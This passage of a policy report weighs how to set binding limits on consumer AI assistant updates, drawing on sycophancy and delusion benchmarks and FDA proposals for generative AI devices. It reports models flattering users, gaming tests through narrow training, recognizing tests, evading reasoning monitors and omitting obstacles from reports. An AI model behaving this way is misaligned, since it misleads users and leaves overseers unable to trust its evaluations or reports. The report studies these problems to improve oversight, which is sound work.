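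Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a wider trend by sending 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. This is good evidence against a steep rise in sycophancy across the industry, but much weaker evidence about any one product. A 60-message test could easily miss a change of a few points, and opening replies reveal little about long conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews several other studies that tracked changes in deployed models and notes that none states how small a change it could detect.

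The companies have much better data, including old versions of their models and records of which users came back. Some of it may come out through legal action. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against the company that October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

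## Can user welfare be measured well enough to set a limit?

A doctor can eventually check software's reading of a chest scan against a diagnosis, but nobody can check an assistant's effect on a person's life that way. People disagree about what a good life is, the effects can take months to appear, and no one sees how the same person would have fared with a different answer.

An acceptance criterion needs a clearly defined quantity, a measurement that gives about the same result when repeated, and good reason to think the quantity matters to the people affected. The criterion for the intensive care software described earlier meets these conditions fairly well. Doctors can agree on what counts as an unstable patient, two teams counting missed episodes should get similar totals, and a missed episode can kill. Even this criterion is a stand-in, since detecting more episodes does not necessarily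 save more patients, but doctors know a lot about what happens when a hospital misses a deteriorating patient.

A change control plan for an AI assistant, like one for a medical device, would have to rely on proxies, but less is known about how well proxies for user welfare work. Flattering answers are easy to count, but their number is only loosely related to user welfare. Surveys of how users are doing measure welfare much more directly, but they are slow and noisy.

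### Counting sycophantic answers

*ELEPHANT* (2025), from the team that later ran the experiments on apologies, introduced a test of what it calls social sycophancy, which means protecting users' self-image too much, either by affirming them when they are in the wrong or by withholding a correction they need. Part of the test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault.

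*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four recent assistants on 1,000 forum posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. A version of GPT-4o graded each reply on whether it validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of events. For a fourth measure, moral sycophancy, the researchers presented the same conflict from each side in separate conversations and asked for a one-word verdict. The assistant failed if it cleared both people.

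They ran everything twice, once through the developer API and once through the public website. The table combines the four measures.

| Assistant | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A reviewer who tested ChatGPT only through the API would have badly underestimated how sycophantic the public version is. No simple correction would fix this, because the gap between API and website varies by company and by measure. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters could not tell which parts of the websites caused the differences. They cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

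The test is moderately repeatable. When Klem and Peters submitted each post to the websites three times, the three grades agreed in 75.8% of cases. For moral sycophancy, which needs no AI grader, agreement was 91.4%.

It is much less clear that the scores track something bad. Comforting a person who has behaved badly can be ordinary kindness, and Reddit users are not a moral authority. Different "sycophancy" tests can also give opposite results. In an earlier comparison of several models, Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A company free to choose its own test could choose one that its model passes.

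Measuring moral sycophancy avoids some of these problems. An assistant that tells both sides of a dispute they did nothing wrong is probably telling at least one of them something false, no matter who was right. But an assistant that blamed everyone would get a perfect score, so a plan would also have to count how often the assistant blames both sides. Asking for one-word verdicts is also very different from how people ask for advice.

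### Following longer conversations

A single reply can't show an assistant gradually going along with a delusion, so *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The histories were split into 589 segments averaging about 19 messages, and each model tested wrote its own reply to every user message. Another model graded the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings for the user, or discouraging self-harm.

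GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors in 15.6% of graded replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20. Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% on behaviors such as professing affection, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before a stretch of conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A plan that tested only short conversations would miss this increase. But researchers can't share the longer histories, because nobody can reliably remove everything that identifies the person.

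The study also shows how easily a baseline can mislead. In the original chats, mostly with GPT-4o, 86.2% of the replies showed delusional behaviors. GPT-4o scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, because the researchers had picked stretches where things went wrong. A company that compared its update with the original chats would therefore seem to have made a huge improvement even if the update changed nothing. For a fair comparison, it would have to rerun the old version on the same messages.

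The histories are fixed, so the user never reacts to the new model's replies. Transluce, an independent research group, instead used 157 simulated users who do react. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviors to grade, though only half of those behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The consumer apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the APIs.

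The weak point in both studies is the grader. DelusionEval's grader agreed with the majority of human annotators on 77.9% of messages, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *CounselBench* (2025) reports that AI graders consistently overrated mental health advice and missed safety problems that human experts had spotted. People find the task hard too. One human rater who worked with Kirgis and colleagues described ChatGPT-5 steering a user away from a delusion and reinforcing it in the same sentence.

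These tests can therefore distinguish a model that feeds delusions most of the time from one that seldom does, but they probably could not be used to enforce a margin of 2 percentage points.

### What OpenAI publishes about emotional reliance

In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. An AI grader checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The company later added a version in which a simulated user keeps the conversation going and tries to draw out bad replies.

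OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, gives six models' scores on this version. The table shows the share of replies that complied with policy.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
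| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 91.1% |

OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT breaks the policy in ordinary use. But they come close to what a change control plan for an assistant would need, because the company ran the same test on successive versions and published declines as well as gains.

Whether an update passes also depends on details that a plan would have to settle, such as which earlier model is the baseline. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points better than GPT-5.3 Instant but 6.6 points worse than the June update it replaced, so it would have passed against the first and failed against the second.

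The share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% in June to 3.9% in August. OpenAI called the two models largely comparable and reported a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. If it used the usual 5% threshold, the emotional reliance test was no more informative than a sample of about 240 independent replies per model, which is far too few to enforce a tight margin. OpenAI did not say how many conversations it used.

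Before the release, OpenAI had also tested the model on live users and seen no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The simulated users may have been unrealistically hostile, or the live trial may have been too crude to detect a rare problem. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. If the self-harm score had been a binding limit measured against the June version, the update would probably have had to wait for re-review.

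OpenAI also writes the policy that defines a bad reply, and it warns that changes to its policies, graders and data make scores from different reports hard to compare. The score measures only what the model writes, so it can't show whether people who use a version that scores 96% become more dependent than people who use one that scores 99%. Only a study of users could determine that.

A company and outside testers can reach different verdicts on the company's safeguards. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), lists gains in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers, and found that some protections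 had got worse. Its testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert, a failure that testing only the model's replies would not reveal.

### Asking users how they are

The most direct way to measure an assistant's effect on users' welfare is to assign people at random to different versions and compare how they fare. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, came close to this. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations on any topic they chose. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages and answered standard questionnaires about loneliness, socializing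 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, yet tended to make them less dependent. Because the same change can improve one measure and worsen another, anyone setting a single pass mark would have to decide beforehand how much added loneliness to accept for a given reduction in dependence.

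Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial's link between heavier use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how people would have done without it.

A company could not repeat this trial for every update. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, updated it again in June and replaced it in August, so a four-week trial of the May version would have ended at about the time the June update replaced it. With 981 people divided between two versions, a trial could also rule out only declines of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

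One trial a year on the accumulated change would be more practical. A random group of volunteers would stay on the old version, and they would answer the same questionnaires as users who receive the updates. The drawback is that these volunteers would miss a year of improvements, including safety improvements.

Like thumbs-up ratings, questionnaires also miss harm that people don't recognize. A company could ask again months later, when the café has opened or failed, but many people would not reply, and those who had stopped using the product might be the least likely to.

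### Training to the test

Once an update's release depends on a score, the company has a strong incentive to train on whatever raises that score. Even honest engineers can do this. They see which conversations the model failed and write similar training examples, and the score improves.

Anthropic researchers measured the effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. When they trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior, the models did better on that test but not on separate audits, so their test scores were no longer good evidence of how they behaved elsewhere.

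The usual answer is to keep the test conversations secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI does something similar when it tests GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Half of those prompts come from an attacking model whose output OpenAI kept out of the training data. Under a change control plan for an assistant, an outside reviewer would have to hold the test set, because otherwise the company would have access to it.

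Keeping test conversations secret, however, stops other researchers from checking and extending the work. Moore and colleagues and Transluce both published theirs for this reason, but a company can now train on them. A reviewer could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by publishing each set after its last use.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help much if the company knows the scoring rules. It could train an assistant to add a sentence of mild criticism to every reply, which might satisfy a grader looking for pushback without changing anyone's mind. Clinicians or other experts would need to read a sample of the replies that passed.

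### Models that recognize a test

An assistant might also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests, and that it told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. According to the news site Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

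Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of many tests without mentioning them. The same system card found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

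It is unclear how much this affects tests of everyday advice. Apollo's figure is for a high reasoning setting, while most ChatGPT replies come from fast settings with little written reasoning. A message about a quarrel with a sister is also harder to recognize as a test than an elaborate scenario about sabotage. But a simulated user who reports a delusion, a failed marriage and a plan to stop taking medication within ten messages may well look like a test.

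Graders can avoid the problem by sampling real conversations, where the model has no test to recognize. Sampling would also cover the finished product, with its memory, system prompt and router. An automated grader could read the sample inside the company and give the reviewer only counts. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given Transluce anonymized information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic and released a privacy-protecting dataset.

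Versions of an assistant are harder to compare using real conversations, because no two conversations are the same. An A/B test allows a comparison of averages, but it exposes people to the update before the company knows the result. A sample of live conversations therefore works best as a check on the tests run before release. If an assistant flatters people much more in real use than in the test, the test underestimates flattery.

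### Good behavior that does not carry over

A model can also pass a test that is honestly run, kept secret and not recognized by the model as a test, and still behave badly elsewhere. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, an assistant trained to question business plans might still side with any user who describes a family quarrel.

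Some training carries over to situations it didn't include. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. But a reviewer can't tell from a passing score whether it came from training that carries over in this way.

A reviewer can still check for narrow training by withholding whole subjects from the company, since new wordings of familiar questions would not reveal it. If the company knows that the plan covers money, health and relationships, the reviewer could also test advice about religion, schooling and lawsuits. Much better results on the known subjects than on the withheld ones would suggest that the training had been narrow. OpenAI now identifies which of its alignment tests it built after training GPT-6 Astra, and cautions that finding no failures does not show that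 a model is reliable in other settings.

### What could be binding now

The best candidates for a binding limit are severe failures in conversations with people in crisis, such as helping with a suicide plan or endorsing a delusion. Clinicians largely agree that these are harmful, so the limit can be justified without first defining a good life. The differences between models are also large compared with the errors in grading. A plan could, for example, require that the assistant reinforce delusions in no more than 10% of a hidden set of long conversations. The tests would run in the consumer app, and clinicians would check a sample of the grades. The best models in Transluce's tests would already meet this limit.

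A plan could also limit moral sycophancy, measured against a frozen baseline and paired with a count of cases in which the assistant blames both sides. The case for this limit is weaker because we don't know how much people lose when an assistant takes their side. But the scoring is simple, and it is hard to defend an assistant that gives opposite accounts of the same quarrel depending on who asks.

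Experts could write an answer key for part of what makes everyday advice good. Although they can't say whether a person should open a café, they can write a case in which the forecast assumes the café will be full every day, and agree that a good answer would mention that assumption. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test of ordinary and urgent mental health conversations, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed professionals. By October, OpenAI was including the test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report for another update. A binding limit on missed warnings could cover only the cases on which the experts agreed.

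Emotional reliance scores are not yet good enough to block a release on their own. They could be if an outside body fixed the definition, kept the test set and required a large enough sample of conversations. For now, a drop like the one in August 2026 should prompt a closer look. So should a rise in validation or softened criticism, which may be flattery or tact.

Users' reports of loneliness, dependence and regret are the measures closest to the welfare that the limits are meant to protect, but they are the least suited to judging a single update. They are best used to test the other measures. If a yearly trial found people growing more dependent on an assistant that had passed every behavioral limit, the reviewer would know that the limits were based on the wrong measures.

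## How are medical regulators adapting the method to generative AI?

Medical regulators now face some of the same measurement problems because companies have begun to build medical products on generative AI, which writes text or creates images instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that mentions PCCPs as one possible way to manage changes to these products, but the agency has not yet made policy on such changes.

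Regulators have few products to learn from. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorized no generative AI devices and none that adapt on their own, according to the transcript of *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared software from UpDoc in which a language model holds the conversation but the underlying protocol is fixed. Under the FDA's definition, this software is a generative AI device only if generative AI is integral to its output or main function.

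### Why generative AI strains a change control plan

The intensive care software described earlier performs one task using a few fixed signals, so its maker can define in advance what counts as an improvement. Suppose instead that a company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers heart patients' questions after they go home. Patients can type anything, and the same question may get a different answer each time. In one conversation, the chatbot might explain a side effect, work out whether a missed dose matters and advise someone to call an ambulance. The maker would need acceptance criteria for each task, but it cannot list every task in advance. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices.

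The maker also has more parts to change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the discussion paper, lists the model, the prompts, how the software looks up documents, the guardrails on its answers, the logic connecting the components and the user interface. Many changes to these parts are hard to describe far enough ahead for a PCCP. For example, a company can plan to retrain a model on more chest X-rays, but it can hardly predict which sentences of a system prompt it will want to rewrite.

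The plans for the fetal ultrasound and sleep software allow broad changes to the engineering. Such permission is harder to justify for the chatbot because it has no single narrow task to test.

In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, FDA official Paulsen (2024) listed further questions that the agency would probably consider for software that keeps adapting by itself. They include how specific a plan can be, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the label will stay up to date.

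Finally, the maker may not control the model. If the heart chatbot runs on another company's foundation model, that company can change which questions the model answers or the wording of its warnings. Under the FDA's procedure, the maker first checks whether its plan lists a change, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the change.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting, on November 20–21, 2024. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that members called PCCPs a useful framework for monitoring devices locally and across many sites. They wanted makers to propose a monitoring plan before sale, especially when little is known about the underlying foundation model. They also discussed releasing a device on a limited scale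 first, checking automatically for drift and false statements, and tracking how often clinicians correct the device.

One member, Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health, pointed to a weakness in any plan fixed in advance, saying that people often don't realize which guardrails they need until something has happened (Craven, 2024, *Generative AI*). Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, wanted monitoring to distinguish a faulty product from one that a clinic has introduced badly.

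The committee met again on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, meaning products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which left products such as ChatGPT largely off the agenda.

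The members' concerns apply to those products too. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that they warned against underestimating how susceptible people are to what an AI tells them, how difficult it is to monitor suicidal thoughts, and how long-term engagement with AI might affect people. The last concern overlaps with the worry about assistants, but it is about how prolonged use affects patients, whatever the company's motives.

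### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper that asks the public 26 questions. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's 2019 paper on machine learning led to key guidance only years later, and that formal policy on generative AI could take just as long.

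The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, such as a heart risk score, to directing people to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. When software only gives advice, telling someone to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advising whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department is high risk. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

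The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can become more directive. The same answer may carry more risk for a patient than for a doctor, who is better able to check it. The agency also counts excessive caution as a possible harm, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department wastes medical care, frightens people and eventually loses their trust.

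Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each position on the grid would require. A maker can therefore place its product on the grid and still not know how much evidence it needs.

### Examining software like a clinician

The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a range of skills rather than every case a doctor might meet, watch the doctor in practice and check again later. The agency would examine the finished product the same way, including its prompts, guardrails and interface, because a foundation model's scores alone are weak evidence about the device built on it.

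The tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would cover safety, clinical skill and consistency across conditions. Some resemble tests for sycophancy and delusion. Innolitics reports that these would check for false reassurance, overconfidence, coercive language, resistance to emotional manipulation, and drift outside the device's role over a long conversation. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. Other tests would repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers stay consistent.

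The maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. It could run the device on past patients' data, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. It could also use shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output. The FDA doesn't think every device would need a prospective study.

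The FDA wants makers to set scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance. Where no single answer is correct, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a typical clinician. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether outside bodies could keep the test data secret and run parts of the assessment.

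In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a consultant on device regulation, identifies a gap in this approach. Acceptance criteria should follow from a statement of what the device has to do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how a maker would write that statement for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should arguably have come first. It matters for a change plan because a frozen test is of little use if it tests the wrong things.

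### Retesting and the range of change controls

After the sale, the maker would use the first assessment as a baseline. The FDA describes three ways of checking the device against it or watching for decline:

- **Repeat testing.** The maker runs the tests again on a schedule, and also after events such as a change of model, and compares the results with preset thresholds.
- **Clinician review.** Independent clinicians grade samples of real inputs and outputs against preset criteria.
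- **Monitoring for decline.** The maker looks for drift caused by new kinds of patients, data or model components, using preset analyses and thresholds.

Other AI systems might do some of this monitoring, but the FDA notes that someone would have to evaluate them too.

Repeat testing suits generative AI because it doesn't require the maker to predict each change. A company can run the same tests whether it rewrites a prompt or replaces the model. But reusing test cases and relying only on a frozen baseline still cause problems.

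The FDA has not decided which changes it would need to review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range from the maker documenting a change in its own quality system to the FDA authorizing it before release, with a PCCP in between. Which option applies might depend on the change.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, a supervised program in which developers and regulators use real products to work through unsettled rules. The program has included a trial of change plans for a tool built on a large language model.

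### When another company changes the model

Device makers can protect themselves against changes to a foundation model mainly through contracts that require the supplier to announce updates and through version pinning, which keeps the device on one fixed version of the model. Hall Render also recommends negotiating audit rights and preparing for the supplier's service to fail. Pinning works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running, and a small device maker may have little power to negotiate better terms.

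A maker can also look for changes itself. Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that a maker rerun a performance test every night to detect an unannounced update. This would catch a large change quickly but could miss a small one. If the device normally gets 5% of cases wrong and the maker tests 500 new cases a night, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1 percentage point, so one night's test could easily miss a rise from 5% to 6%. And if chance sets off the alarm on 2.5% of nights, the maker will investigate about nine false alarms a year.

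The FDA has also suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", based on a program it already runs. A foundation model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures, test results and guardrails, along with commitments about announcing updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their submissions without seeing its contents. Reviewers would then no longer need to piece together the same information for every product that uses the model.

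Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, because a master file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use. The file itself would not stop a developer from updating the model, so its value would depend on update commitments that developers may not want to make. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

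### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards.

Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the trade, but it is right about the limits of studying a single version when a product changes every few weeks.

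Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through. Earlier guidance also said that data collected after sale could fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Lenz adds that the FDA's quality rules require makers to re-verify a device when its design changes, but generative AI may get worse without any distinct change. Some of the monitoring proposals may therefore need new legal authority.

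Monitoring protects patients only if it measures the right thing and someone acts on the result. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health gave the advisory committee an example in 2024, though it did not involve generative AI. In the summer of 2020, a tool for detecting COVID pneumonia changed clinical decisions for one in five patients who had a chest X-ray there. The tool became less useful once COVID tests were easy to get, and the hospital turned it off by the end of the year. The hospital could make that decision because it had studied the tool's effect on care, which many hospitals would not have done.

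### Where the commenters disagree

The FDA stopped taking comments on October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

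Other groups had taken positions in consultations before the August paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. In later comments on monitoring, quoted by MedTech Dive, AdvaMed opposed uniform requirements and argued that duplicative rules could harm safety and innovation. By contrast, the consumer group Public Citizen urged stricter oversight in 2024 than the current requirements provide.

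Longhurst also asked for more than the industry did, urging the FDA to reconsider using the 510(k) route for AI algorithms and calling for new powers to demand data on patient outcomes. But he thought hospitals should share the burden, with regulators requiring them to test and monitor AI locally.

### What carries over to a general assistant

Several of the FDA's ideas would work for an assistant almost unchanged. A reviewer could test the finished product, repeat the tests after any significant change, and have independent experts grade a sample of real conversations. The two-axis grid could help reviewers decide where to set the strictest limits. For example, telling someone to quit their job and put their savings into a café is directive and could do serious harm. Under the FDA's reasoning, adding a suggestion to consult an accountant would not change that.

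Shadow deployment could be especially useful because, unlike an A/B test, it would not expose users to the update. The new version would answer real messages in the background, and graders would compare its replies with the ones users saw. But users never respond to the hidden replies, so the test can't show how a conversation with the new version would have gone.

Upstream changes are a smaller problem for the largest assistants, because OpenAI and Anthropic train the models behind their own products and know when a model changes. But the FDA wants to rely on a separation between the product's seller and the model's developer. Here they are the same company, so independent graders would matter more.

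Medical devices and general assistants differ most in purpose and standards. A medical device has an intended use, so a reviewer can tell when it has strayed from that use. A general assistant may help with tax forms, poems and divorces, so a plan has no comparable boundary to enforce. Clinicians also share a standard of care against which a panel can judge an unusual answer, but no profession has an agreed standard for most of the advice people ask an assistant to give.

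The FDA's proposals also focus mainly on whether a device performs its medical task competently and safely. A chatbot for heart patients could pass every test while encouraging them to talk to it for an hour a day. The 2025 committee's concern about long-term engagement suggests that medical regulators may eventually have to measure engagement too, but they do not yet have an acceptance criterion for it that reviewers of AI assistants could adopt.

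## What would a change control plan for an assistant contain?

No company or regulator appears to have published a change control plan for a consumer AI assistant, but researchers have worked out pieces of one. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society sorted updates into eight types so that an update's type could determine how thoroughly it is assessed.

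*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a scheme for businesses that build products on another company's model. The business writes down minimum standards, for example that 95% of the database code the model writes must pass its tests. If a new version misses a standard, the business doesn't adopt it until someone has reviewed the problem. Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, and admit they chose their thresholds by intuition. Ordinary users of an assistant can't protect themselves this way, because the company that provides it moves them to the new version.

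*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) comes closest to a technical counterpart of a PCCP. Before training, the developer declares which subjects an update should affect and publishes a code computed from the declaration, so that others can detect any later rewording. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same questions and counts how many answers changed outside the declared subjects. When Usama and Qadir trained an open model on medical questions in the ordinary way, 9.9% of its answers on other subjects changed too. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by about a point, so average scores would have hidden how many answers had changed. Training the model to keep its old answers on a sample of other questions reduced the figure to 3.3%.

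Usama and Qadir got these results on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, and they could not certify any update. A plan for an assistant therefore can't usefully limit how many replies change, but it can limit how often the assistant gives certain kinds of bad replies.

The illustrative plan below has the FDA's three parts: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol for testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

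### Listing changes by layer

A medical device maker can list its planned changes one by one, but an assistant's company can't predict every edit, so its plan would have to list kinds of change and set bounds on each. The FDA allows this to some extent, noting that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The plan would list the changes for each layer of the product separately.

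| Layer | A change the plan could allow | A change that would need re-review |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining by the same method on newer data of the same kind | Training on a new kind of data, such as users' private conversations |
| Reward signals | Adjusting how much an existing signal counts, within a stated range | Adding a signal based on approval, time spent or return visits |
| System prompt | Rewording instructions about format or tone | Removing an instruction that keeps the assistant within a limit |
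| Memory | Storing more facts about a user, up to a stated amount | Using memory to decide how often to disagree with the user |
| Routing | Sending more hard questions to a slower model | Changing which model answers people in distress |

Changes to an assistant's written instructions are easier to review than changes to its weights. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which is about AI agents in lending, says that a reviewer expects every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. An edit to written instructions can have all four, but a weight update alters the model's parameters all at once, and nobody can break it down into named changes. The paper's system therefore keeps the model fixed and can rewrite only its own instructions and use of tools. A company that wants to improve its assistant's abilities can't keep the model fixed, but it could reasonably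 accept stricter tests for new weights than for a reworded prompt.

A change in one layer can also make up for a fault in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The same weights could therefore stay within a limit on unreported obstacles in Codex but exceed it in a product without the instructions. A plan would have to require testing of each finished product, and it should list the added instructions as a safeguard so that nobody deletes them in a routine edit.

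The company must also list the products and features through which people use the assistant. According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT requests made through Siri and Apple's writing tools switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with Apple's 2025 operating systems. Someone could get a new model that way without opening ChatGPT.

### Testing, release and rollback

The protocol would name the behavioral limits for each permitted kind of change and the tests for those limits. An outside reviewer would keep the test conversations and, for every update, run the new version and the frozen baseline on conversations new to both, with the same grader. The plan would also cap the number of updates a year, because the error budget has to cover all of them.

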